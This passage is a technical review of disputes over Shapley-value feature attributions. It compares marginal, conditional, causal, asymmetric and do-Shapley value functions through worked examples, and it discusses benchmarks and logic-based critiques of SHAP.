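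Their other main experiment concerns discrimination. They trained a network on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty on using the person's sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero, but the conditional values for the two networks were similar. In the example's notation, $x_1$ is sex and $x_2$ is a set of other features that reveals it. Frye and colleagues think the marginal value of zero hides a bias that is still there.

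Sundararajan and Najmi discuss almost the same case and reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose fairness requires that the model not use a feature, and it doesn't. Conditional values may still give the feature a lot of credit, and an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. The two teams agree on the facts here. An auditor needs the marginal answer to learn whether the formula contains sex, and something closer to the conditional one to learn whether the predictions carry information about sex.

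### Experiments that assume their own answer

Both camps have published simulations in which their preferred value function performs best. Aas and colleagues acknowledge that explanations generally have no ground truth, so they simulated data for which they could compute "the true Shapley values", meaning the conditional ones. With three equally correlated features and a linear model, KernelSHAP had a larger average error than every alternative they tried once the correlation exceeded 0.05. With ten skewed features and a boosted-tree model, its error was 1.18, compared with 0.20 for their best method.

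Janzing and colleagues ran a similar experiment, also with three correlated, normally distributed features and a linear model. Their ground truth was each feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. KernelSHAP came closer to it than shapr, the package that implements Aas and colleagues' conditional methods. But for a linear model that formula is the marginal Shapley value, which KernelSHAP estimates, so KernelSHAP was bound to come closer, just as the conditional methods were in the other experiment.

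The choice of ground truth can matter as much on real data. Aas and colleagues explained a mortgage-default model with 28 features, which they sorted into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk the most according to their method lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP. They trust their own explanation more because of the simulations, but that reasoning depends on the conditional value function being the right ground truth.

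### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) tried to settle the dispute by arguing that each answer suits a different purpose. They call marginal values "true to the model" and recommend them for explaining why a particular model made a prediction. Conditional values, which they call "true to the data", suit someone who wants to learn about the world and cares little about the particular model.

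For the first purpose they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them, in that order, to their averages. The predicted risk (in log odds) fell much further with the marginal ranking. It was bound to, because setting a feature to its average in a linear model changes the output by exactly the feature's marginal Shapley value, so following the marginal ranking always makes the most effective change next. In the duplicate-feature example, the same test would set $x_1$ to 0.5 and the output would not change.

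The second experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients. The team picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise, and fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from each correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they give some credit to dropped genes that are correlated with the kept ones. However, marginal values did about as well when the team replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. The same effect appears in the duplicate-feature example, where a model that outputs $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ has marginal Shapley values of 0.25 and 0.25, the same as the conditional values of the model $x_2$. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. For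 linear models at least, the strongest argument for conditional values therefore also supports fitting a different model.

Chen and colleagues' distinction explains why sensible people disagree, but many uses don't fall clearly on one side of it. In the discrimination audit, the auditor is asking about a particular model, which suggests marginal values. Yet Chen and colleagues suggest conditional values for finding a hidden dependence on a sensitive feature, though they add that a plain correlation analysis could also find it. The distinction doesn't settle the case of a rejected applicant either. If she changes $x_1$ in real life, $x_2$ may or may not change with it. Neither value function contains that information, and finding it would require a causal graph.

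An explanation can also be true to the data without measuring a feature's effect. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are genes and only $x_2$ affects the drug response, the conditional answer still gives each gene half the credit. That's a reasonable way to decide which genes to test next. The split also depends on which columns the analyst includes in the explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model on four features of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. When they added that unused feature to the explanation, it received credit and the others lost some. In the two-feature example, $x_2$ gets 0.5 if it is the only feature in the explanation, 0.25 if the explanation includes one copy, and 0.05 if it includes nine.

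Some researchers reject the compromise. Rozenfeld thinks the conditional approach is unsound for any purpose because it treats correlation as causation, and that the trouble marginal values have with unfamiliar inputs is a practical problem that better data or models can reduce. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) advises against Shapley-based explanations of either kind, except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

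### What the software computes and what recent work recommends

Most SHAP users today get the marginal answer. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the marginal value function has become dominant, that the most common open-source packages use it, and that Lundberg and colleagues adopted it in 2020 because of its causal interpretation. TreeSHAP offers two algorithms, one that follows the tree's own branch frequencies and one that computes marginal values. Recent releases default to marginal values, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The shapr package still computes conditional values. Two analysts with different packages can therefore report (0, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25) for the same prediction, and both can call the result Shapley values.

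The research literature hasn't settled on a default either. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and leaves out marginal values. *RelShap* (2026) adds another value function, for tables in which one column determines another. This function computes a missing column from the known columns when they determine it, and otherwise samples it from the whole dataset. If the analyst declares that $x_1$ determines $x_2$, the Shapley values in the example are (0.25, 0.25). If she declares only that $x_2$ determines $x_1$, they are (0, 0.5).

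Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, respond to this variety with a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that rely on attributions. They argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Researchers following the checklist would state the choices that define their method, including the reference point and the value function, which Sarpong and Commey say is often the most consequential choice for Shapley-based methods. Such a checklist takes little effort and would resolve many apparent contradictions between studies, but it wouldn't settle which value function an analyst should choose.

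Statisticians have raised a more basic objection, mostly about global importance, which is a feature's importance across a whole population rather than for one prediction. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, question whether Shapley's axioms suit statistics at all. The axioms refer to every subset of features, though most subsets make poor models whose behaviour nobody cares about. They also require importance to add up, which is doubtful when features interact. The resulting numbers have no clear meaning, since a feature with ten times the Shapley value of another isn't clearly ten times as important. Verdinelli and Wasserman compare Shapley values with LOCO (leave out covariates), which measures how much the prediction error grows when one drops a feature and refits the model.

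LOCO gives both duplicate features zero, because either can replace the other. If the outcome equals $x_2$, the global Shapley values split its variance of 0.25 equally, giving each feature 0.125. Verdinelli and Wasserman call such effects correlation distortion and propose that importance shouldn't depend on how the features are correlated. They recommend a version of LOCO that divides by the part of the feature that the others can't predict. For exact duplicates that part is zero, so the corrected measure is undefined (0/0). They concede that removing the effect of correlation introduces other biases and that no measure is perfect.

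Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, doubt that correlation always distorts importance. If the number of rooms and the floor area of a house carry much the same information, an analyst may want to discount both. Their minimal axiom gives a feature zero importance exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond the other features. Shapley values fail this axiom. *MinShap* (2026) raises the same objection and replaces the average over orderings with a rule aimed at redundancy. Read literally, the minimal axiom gives both identical features zero importance, although together they determine the outcome. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid this by assuming that no feature is an exact function of the others, and they suggest removing duplicates beforehand. That is sensible for a scientist choosing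 variables, but it doesn't help someone who must explain a deployed model that already has both columns.

### What a benchmark commits itself to

A benchmark that marks (0.25, 0.25) as wrong treats an explanation as a description of the model's formula. Two models that agree on every real input can then have different correct explanations, and the model's output on impossible inputs can change the ground truth. If a model doesn't use sex directly but infers it perfectly from other features, the explanation must also give sex no credit. Compare-xAI's test for an unused feature applies this standard. Belaid and colleagues meant to exclude debatable tests, so they should at least have labelled this one as debatable, since Aas and colleagues had already defended the conditional answer.

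A benchmark that marks (0, 0.5) as wrong treats an explanation as describing the information that features carry about the output. A feature can then get credit even if the model doesn't use it, and a feature's share changes when someone adds or deletes an unused column. The benchmark's designer also has to know the joint distribution of the features, which in practice means using synthetic data, as XAI-Bench does for its GT-Shapley metric.

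In both cases the score mostly depends on which value function a method uses. On the duplicate features, a perfect marginal implementation and a perfect conditional one each have an error of 0.25 per feature under the other's ground truth. Scoring each method against the value function it is meant to compute would separate this choice from real mistakes. A method that gives $x_1$ 0.1 has a bug or a sampling error, whether it is meant to be marginal or conditional. The answer (0.5, 0) is also wrong under both value functions. A benchmark could avoid the dispute by using only independent features, but then it couldn't detect the errors that correlated features cause. Aas and colleagues note that features in real datasets are very rarely independent.

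## Do Shapley values show causes? One model under three causal graphs

Janzing and colleagues defended the marginal answer with a causal argument, and many people who use SHAP read its values as causes anyway. They may be asking either of two questions. A lender's engineer wants to know what made the model give an applicant a high risk score, which is a question about a program that anyone with access can run on any input. The applicant wants to know what would make her less likely to default, and that depends on the world outside the model, where changing one thing often changes others. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) describes this distinction as crucial but easy to overlook.

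A third question, between these two, is how the model's score would change if the applicant's circumstances changed, along with everything that depends on them. Several researchers have built Shapley values that answer it. Computing any of them requires knowing which features cause which, and that information may be in neither the model nor the data.

### The same data under three graphs

In the earlier example, the model outputs $x_2$, the two features are always equal, each is 1 in half of the rows, and the input is (1, 1). The features could always match because $x_1$ causes $x_2$, because $x_2$ causes $x_1$, or because something hidden causes both. A causal graph shows which of these is true with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

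Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, studied the same model with imperfectly correlated features and gave an everyday example of each graph. If $x_1$ is the season and $x_2$ the temperature, then $x_1$ causes $x_2$, and the model might predict bike rentals from temperature alone. If $x_1$ is the temperature and $x_2$ the season, then $x_2$ causes $x_1$, and the model might predict hotel bookings from the season. In the third example, the features are obesity and sleep apnoea, which might share a genetic cause, and the model predicts hours of sleep.

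Their value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right].$$

The "do" marks an intervention, in which we set the features in $S$ to their values and let the others respond according to the graph. Setting a feature changes its effects but not its causes.

In the example, only the value of setting $x_1$ alone depends on the graph. Under all three graphs, $v$ is 0.5 with nothing set and 1 whenever $x_2$ is set. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_1$ to 1 makes $x_2$ equal 1 too, so $v$ is 1. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, or a hidden factor causes both, setting $x_1$ doesn't affect $x_2$, which is 1 in half of the cases, so $v$ is 0.5.

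| Graph | $v$ with only $x_1$ set | $x_1$ set first | $x_2$ set first | Causal Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1 | $x_1$ adds 0.5, $x_2$ adds 0 | $x_2$ adds 0.5, $x_1$ adds 0 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.5 | $x_1$ adds 0, $x_2$ adds 0.5 | $x_2$ adds 0.5, $x_1$ adds 0 | (0, 0.5) |
| Hidden common cause | 0.5 | $x_1$ adds 0, $x_2$ adds 0.5 | $x_2$ adds 0.5, $x_1$ adds 0 | (0, 0.5) |

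The model and the data are identical in all three rows. A method that receives only the model and the data must give the same answer for all three graphs, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. Collecting more data wouldn't help. *Causal SHAP* (2025) gets its graph from causal discovery algorithms, which infer a graph from data, but no such algorithm could determine the right graph here, because swapping two identical columns leaves the data unchanged.

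The two answers in the table are the conditional and marginal Shapley values. Heskes and colleagues proved that causal values equal the marginal ones if hidden common causes produce all the dependence between features, and equal the conditional ones if all the features influence one another. So someone who reads marginal values as facts about the world has assumed a graph in which no feature affects any other. Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that marginal values suit causal reasoning on the implicit assumption that one can change each feature independently. When $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the causal values match the conditional ones for this model, but not in general. For a model that outputs $x_1$, the same graph gives causal values of (0.5, 0), while the conditional values are still 0.25 each.

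### Direct and indirect effects

Heskes and colleagues also split each feature's contribution into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the expected prediction when we plug in the feature's value while the other unknown features keep their distribution. The indirect effect is the further change when those other features respond. Suppose $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and we set $x_1$ first. The direct effect is 0, because the model does not use $x_1$, and the indirect effect is 0.5, because $x_2$ becomes 1. If we set $x_2$ first, both effects of $x_1$ are 0. The average over the two orders, 0.25, is therefore entirely indirect. Marginal values contain only direct effects, so a root cause that acts only through other features gets a value of 0.

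Heskes and colleagues compared marginal and causal Shapley values for a boosted-tree model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., assuming that the season can affect the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The marginal values for the two days were nearly the same, with most of the credit going to temperature. The causal values also credited the season, so they differed between the days. This makes sense because 13 degrees is cool for October and mild for December. The causal version is more informative for someone who thinks in seasons, but the researchers leave it to future user studies to test whether it serves practitioners better.

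The method doesn't need a complete graph. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the dependence within each group comes from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. The method assumes that groups don't share hidden causes. The analyst also has to model how the features are distributed, and Heskes and colleagues assumed a multivariate normal distribution.

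### Putting causes first

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) had already used causal knowledge in a different way. It keeps the conditional value function but averages only over the orderings in which known causes come before their effects. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, the only such ordering is $x_1$, then $x_2$. Learning $x_1$ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1 and learning $x_2$ adds nothing, so the values are (0.5, 0).

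This gives up the symmetry axiom but keeps the other three. Frye and his co-authors argue that symmetry is often unwanted, because one may prefer to give all the credit to a root cause and none to its copy.

| Method | $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Conditional | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
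| Causal | (0.25, 0.25) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Asymmetric | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

Heskes and colleagues criticise the last entry in the bottom row. With a common cause, neither feature comes first, so both orders stay in the average and $x_1$ gets credit although setting it would change nothing. Combining the causes-first orderings with the "do" value function corrects this. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) notes that the two versions are equivalent when the graph is known, so they differ only when part of the graph is hidden.

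Shapley values can differ even when the causal graph is known. Frye and his co-authors also describe a variant that puts effects first, to favour immediate causes over root causes. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, that variant gives (0, 0.5). So for the same graph, the credit can go entirely to the root cause, entirely to the immediate cause, or half to each. Heskes and colleagues think the choice depends on context and that asymmetric values make most sense when events have a clear order in time.

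Asymmetric values are also sensitive to a mistaken arrow. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature's Shapley value is 0.25. If an analyst adds an arrow from $x_1$ to $x_2$ with strength zero, meaning no influence, the asymmetric values become (0, 0.5), while the symmetric causal values stay at 0.25 each.

Asymmetric Shapley values are useful even with very little causal knowledge. Frye and his co-authors trained a network to predict income from census records, and assumed only that age, sex, race and native country come before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it affects marital status, occupation and working hours, which also predict income. Sex was credited with about 3 points of the model's 85% accuracy, a large share given that always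 guessing the more common income class would be right 76% of the time. The assumption is about as safe as a causal assumption can be, since education, for example, can't change a person's age. Orderings among a lender's other features would be much easier to dispute.

### Why the SHAP developers warn against causal use

All these methods explain a prediction, but none of them corrects a model that has learned a misleading pattern. This is the main concern in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-creator Scott Lundberg.

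Dillon and colleagues argue that "making correlations transparent does not make them causal". They simulated 10,000 subscribers and trained a boosted-tree model to predict renewals from eight features. SHAP showed that customers who reported more bugs were more likely to renew, and that customers with larger discounts were less likely to. Both patterns help prediction. But in the simulation, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal, and a discount slightly raises it. Customers who need the product more are more likely to report bugs and get smaller discounts, and the data don't record need.

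Causal Shapley values wouldn't help with the discounts. Even with a correct graph of the recorded features, they would show that a larger discount lowers the predicted chance of renewal. The prediction does fall, but a larger discount doesn't make the customer less likely to renew.

The article works through the other features to find out when SHAP does match the true effects:

- The state of the economy is independent of everything else in the simulation, recorded or not, and its SHAP values match its effect well.
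- Advertising has no effect, but the model uses it because it summarises monthly usage and recent upgrades, which do matter. Double machine learning, a causal method that removes what the other features can predict from both advertising and renewal and then compares the remainders, correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85).
- Sales calls matter more than SHAP suggests, because the model gives much of their credit to customer interactions, which the calls increase. In the simulation's formula, a call adds 0.005 to a customer's renewal score directly, 0.015 through interactions and 0.018 through greater need for the product. Retraining with sales calls as the only feature brought the SHAP values closer to the full effect.
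- Discounts defeat both approaches. Double machine learning also estimated a large negative effect, since it can't adjust for a need that nobody recorded.

For a case like the discounts, Dillon and colleagues recommend an experiment or some other source of randomness. They conclude that SHAP is generally not appropriate for measuring causal effects to inform policy, unless the features vary because of an experiment. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) goes further and treats attributions without causal evidence at best as hints for forming hypotheses.

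### Explaining the outcome instead of the prediction

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) used the subscriber example to motivate *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*. Their do-Shapley values use the same formula as causal Shapley values but replace the model's prediction with the real outcome, such as renewal. This addresses the applicant's kind of question, but it's much harder because we can run a model on any input but can't observe what the same customer would have done under different conditions.

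Jung and colleagues proved that do-Shapley values are the only feature contributions that meet four causal requirements. The contributions must add up to the effect of setting all the features. A feature with no causal effect must get zero. Features with equal causal power must get equal credit. The contributions of any subset must approximate the effect of setting that subset.

Do-Shapley values require a full causal graph, including the places where hidden causes act. The effects must also be identifiable, meaning that they can be calculated from observed data, given the graph. Jung and colleagues showed that they are identifiable if no chain of hidden common causes connects a feature to something it directly affects. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, later proved that it is enough to check the effect of each feature on its own, so 20 features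 need 20 checks instead of about a million.

The SHAP developers' data fail this check. A hidden need for the product affects both the discount and the renewal, and the discount also affects the renewal, so we can't separate the two influences using these data. In their version of the example, Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by recording product need as a feature.

If two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal, no row has $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, so we can't tell from the data whether a real outcome depends on $x_1$, $x_2$ or both. The methods for estimating do-Shapley values assume that every combination of values can occur, which rules out such data. We avoid the problem in the three-graph example only because we are explaining a model, which we can run at (1, 0).

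The other obstacle was estimation, because each set of features could need its own formula and fitted models. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, instead train one simulator that follows the graph and reproduces the data, then run every intervention in it. To show why a graph is needed, they use a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Marginal values don't account for education helping people reach senior jobs. Conditional values let education change the expected age, although giving someone a degree doesn't make them older.

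Parafita and colleagues also skip redundant interventions. If $x_1$ affects the outcome only through $x_2$, setting both has the same effect as setting $x_2$ alone, so the two-feature example needs three values of $v$ instead of four. In random sparse graphs with up to 20 features, where each possible arrow had a 10% chance of existing, this removed about 90% of the calculations for the larger graphs. Witter and colleagues turned the same idea into an exact algorithm whose running time grows with the number of sets left after removing these duplicates.

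In 30 repeated simulations, the simulators that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and marginal values were far from the target. The target was the do-Shapley value under the true graph, and each simulator received that graph. The experiment therefore measures estimation error but not the effect of drawing the graph wrongly, which is the mistake a practitioner is most likely to make. Parafita and colleagues list sensitivity to a wrong graph as a limitation.

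### Does needing a graph count against Shapley values?

In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues count the need for causal reasoning as a drawback of the whole approach. They argue that both standard value functions are flawed, because marginal values depend on impossible inputs and conditional values change when someone adds a copy of a column. With conditional values, two fairness audits of the same function can disagree because one includes a feature that duplicates a sensitive one. Asymmetric values fix the problem with copies by giving zero to a copy that is a known effect of the original. But the results then depend on how much causal knowledge the analyst supplies, which Kumar and colleagues consider a significant limitation.

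Rozenfeld replies that leaving out the graph only hides the assumptions. He shows that, for two features, conditional values are the average of the asymmetric values for the two opposite arrows. In the example, the average of (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) is (0.25, 0.25). An analyst who uses conditional values without choosing an arrow is in effect averaging over both. Rozenfeld regards the ability to use causal information as one of the framework's main strengths. This is a good answer to the complaint that causal reasoning adds needless complexity, but in giving it he concedes that Shapley's axioms can't produce a causal explanation on their own.

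Kumar and colleagues' other objection is that the axioms don't match what people want from an explanation, and a causal graph does little to answer it. They single out additivity (the linearity axiom), which game theorists have described as mathematically convenient and less innocuous than the other axioms. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, and their values are 10 and 0.1. The output is 1, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Lowering the second feature by 0.1 reduces the output to zero, while lowering the first by 0.1 reduces it by only 1%. Equal credit is a defensible account of why the output differs from its average of zero, because setting either feature to its average would give zero, but it's a poor guide to which small change matters.

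They also draw on research about how people explain things. People usually explain why one thing happened rather than another, but Shapley values compare a prediction with the average prediction, which may not match any real case. In the two-feature example, the average is 0.5, but the model outputs only 0 or 1.

People also pick out some causes and leave out others. In an example that Kumar and colleagues take from this research, a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. Relative to a beetle with none of the three conditions, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. They also rank the temperature first, so the dispute is about whether the mutations deserve any credit.

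The clearest case concerns someone who wants to change a result. Suppose a model has one normally distributed feature $x$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and outputs $2 - (x-1)^2$. The average output is 0 and a person with $x = 1$ gets 2, so the feature's Shapley value is 2. Seeing a large positive value for an above-average feature, this person might try to raise the feature further, but any change lowers the score. A causal graph would not help, because there is only one feature and it plainly causes the output. Advising this person requires computing what each available change would do.

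### Whether the papers contradict one another

Belaid and colleagues excluded the causal interpretation of SHAP values from Compare-xAI because one paper defends it and another rejects it as false. The two papers' claims conflict less than this suggests.

Janzing and colleagues defend a causal reading only of the program. They write that they are "not talking about the causal relation between any features in the real world". They point out that Sundararajan and Najmi don't take a causal perspective. Sundararajan and Najmi also want a feature that the model ignores to get zero, so their paper doesn't refute the claim about the program.

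Kumar and colleagues come closest to rejecting the causal reading. Besides objecting to impossible inputs, they argue that marginal values don't show what a particular change would do, because each Shapley value averages many contributions and the effect of changing one input is only one of them.

Janzing and Blöbaum, who defended marginal values, also co-wrote the do-Shapley paper. The paper states that marginal values match do-Shapley values for a model's output when the features don't affect one another, and generally differ when some features affect others. A benchmark can therefore test the claim about the program with a model and a dataset, as Compare-xAI's unused-feature test does. To test a claim about the world, it would also have to specify a causal graph and give it to the methods it scores. KernelSHAP and LIME don't accept one as input.

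## Exact Shapley values that give an irrelevant feature the credit

The disputes so far have involved correlated features or a causal graph that the model doesn't contain. Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and Olivier Létoffé, who apply formal logic to machine learning, criticize Shapley values in cases that involve neither. In their examples the features are independent and every combination of values is equally likely, so marginal and conditional value functions agree. The Shapley values are computed exactly, so there is no sampling error.

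Their simplest model, from *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), has two yes/no features and outputs 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1. The feature $x_2$ affects the output only when $x_1$ is 0.

| | $x_2 = 0$ | $x_2 = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| $x_1 = 1$ | 1 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is the output of 1 at (1, 1). Here $x_1$ alone determines the output, since changing $x_2$ has no effect while $x_1$ stays at 1. We need the expected output for each set of known features to compute the Shapley values. It is 0.75 if we know neither feature, 1 if we know only $x_1$, 1.25 if we know only $x_2$ (the average of 1.5 and 1), and 1 if we know both.

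| Order in which the features become known | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 0.25 |

So the feature that fixes the output gets nothing, and the feature that can't change it gets all the credit.

### What "irrelevant" means here

The critics use a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

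In the example, $x_1$ alone is sufficient, but $x_2$ alone is not, because the output at (0, 1) is 1.5. The two together are sufficient but not minimal, since $x_1$ is sufficient without $x_2$. The only minimal sufficient set therefore contains just $x_1$, so $x_2$ is irrelevant.

One can also look for the minimal sets of features whose alteration can change the prediction. A duality theorem shows that a feature appears in at least one of these sets exactly when it appears in at least one minimal sufficient set. An irrelevant feature is therefore never needed to keep or change a prediction, which is a stronger condition than having a small effect.

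When the output is a number, the analyst also has to decide how large a change counts. Létoffé and colleagues state a tolerance of 0.5 for this model and treat any output within it as unchanged. By that rule 1.5 is the same prediction as 1, so $x_2$ is sufficient on its own and therefore relevant. Their tables are correct only with a smaller tolerance. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026), a later overview by the critics, requires the outputs to be equal, which fixes the example. The slip is minor, but it shows that the choice of tolerance can make an irrelevant feature relevant.

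### Keeping Shapley's formula and changing the value function

The critics blame the value function rather than Shapley's formula, because the value function averages the model's output over inputs that have little to do with the prediction. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, show this by adding a parameter $\alpha$ to the model. The output is still 1 whenever $x_1$ is 1, but it is $1 - 6\alpha$ at (0, 0) and $1 + 2\alpha$ at (0, 1). Setting $\alpha$ to 0.25 gives the model above. The Shapley values at (1, 1) are 0 for $x_1$ and $\alpha$ for $x_2$. With $\alpha = 100$, $x_2$ gets 100, although the output is unchanged for every input with $x_1 = 1$.

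Exact Shapley values can still credit an irrelevant feature when they are computed with a fixed baseline. Létoffé and colleagues use a model that outputs 1 if $x_1$ is 1 and $2x_2$ otherwise, with (0, 0) as the baseline. At (1, 1), $x_1$ gets a Shapley value of 0 and $x_2$ gets 1, even though $x_1 = 1$ alone fixes the output.

Their "corrected SHAP scores" use a value function that is 1 if the known features are sufficient for the prediction and 0 if they aren't. A feature then gets credit in an ordering only if adding it makes the known features sufficient. Shapley and Martin Shubik measured voting power the same way in 1954, crediting the voter who turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

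| Known features | Expected output | Sufficient? (1 = yes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1.25 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Resulting values for ($x_1$, $x_2$) | (0, 0.25) | (1, 0) |

For every nonzero $\alpha$, the corrected score of $x_1$ is 1 because $x_1$ completes the guarantee in both orderings. Létoffé and colleagues proved that a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. The corrected scores also work for classes with no numerical order, such as types of tumour, for which an expected output makes no sense.

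But the corrected scores can't do much of what people use SHAP for. They are never negative, so they can't show whether a feature pushed a risk estimate up or down. They add up to 1 if some input would change the prediction and to 0 otherwise, so a lender couldn't use them to divide an 18-point gap between an applicant's risk and the average among the features. They can also change abruptly with the tolerance. In the example, a tolerance just under 0.5 gives (1, 0), a tolerance of 0.5 gives (0.5, 0.5), and a tolerance of 1.5 gives (0, 0), because every output then counts as the same prediction.

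The corrected scores are also harder to compute. For some families of logical circuits, researchers have fast algorithms for exact SHAP values, but Létoffé and colleagues proved that computing the corrected scores for those circuits is NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. Their tool, nuSHAP, therefore samples orderings of the features. For complex models it also uses a sample of rows to judge whether a set of features is sufficient, and a set passes if every row that matches the input on those features has the same prediction as the input. But if only one applicant in the sample earns exactly $41,317, that income is sufficient by itself, because no other row has that income. Marques-Silva and colleagues let the analyst treat nearby values as equal, but the scores then depend on how close the values must be, which was also a problem for conditional Shapley values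 on the diabetes data.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST digits, with both tools using the same samples. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives the most weight to the top ranks. On average it was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises, below 0.4 for a model of census incomes, and 0 for the digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which is fair for the digits but overstated for the irises. The experiment can't show which ranking is better, because nuSHAP is only known to do better on the standard that defines it.

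Létoffé and colleagues also propose an easier fix that keeps the SHAP software. The analyst replaces the model with a yes/no model that outputs 1 if the original prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes, then runs SHAP on that. In the two-feature example the new model is simply $x_1$, so the values are (0.5, 0). On six small decision trees, the ordinary software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. The critics had already used these trees to show SHAP failing, so 43 in 112 isn't an estimate of how often it usually fails. The fix isn't guaranteed to work either, because exact Shapley values can credit irrelevant features even when the model is a yes/no function.

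### How often it happens, and in which models

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,576 predictions.

| What went wrong | Functions where it happens for at least one input |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value | 99.67% |
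| An irrelevant feature ranks above a relevant one | 61.72% |
| A relevant feature has a Shapley value of exactly zero | 11.90% |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero value and a relevant one has zero | 3.96% |

These percentages make the problem look more common than it is, because a function counts even if the problem occurs on only one of its 16 inputs. The wrong ranking occurs in 105,184 predictions, about 10% of the total. Every irrelevant feature ranks above every relevant one in a little over 1,500 predictions, or roughly 0.15%.

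Huang and Marques-Silva also trained decision trees on six public datasets with six to ten yes/no features. Depending on the tree, an irrelevant feature ranked above a relevant one for 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, and for more than half of inputs in three of the trees. Unlike in the two-feature example, no relevant feature got a value of exactly zero. Datasets like these encode logical rules (one asks whether at least three of nine features are present), which suits a standard based on logic. A credit model with continuous inputs may behave quite differently.

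The same experiments showed a separate problem with the SHAP package, which ranked the features in the same order as the exact Shapley values for only 113 of the 3,200 inputs.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features, not just four. The proofs join smaller functions using one or two extra features that act as switches. The problem therefore doesn't disappear as the number of features grows, but the proofs don't establish how often it occurs in trained models.

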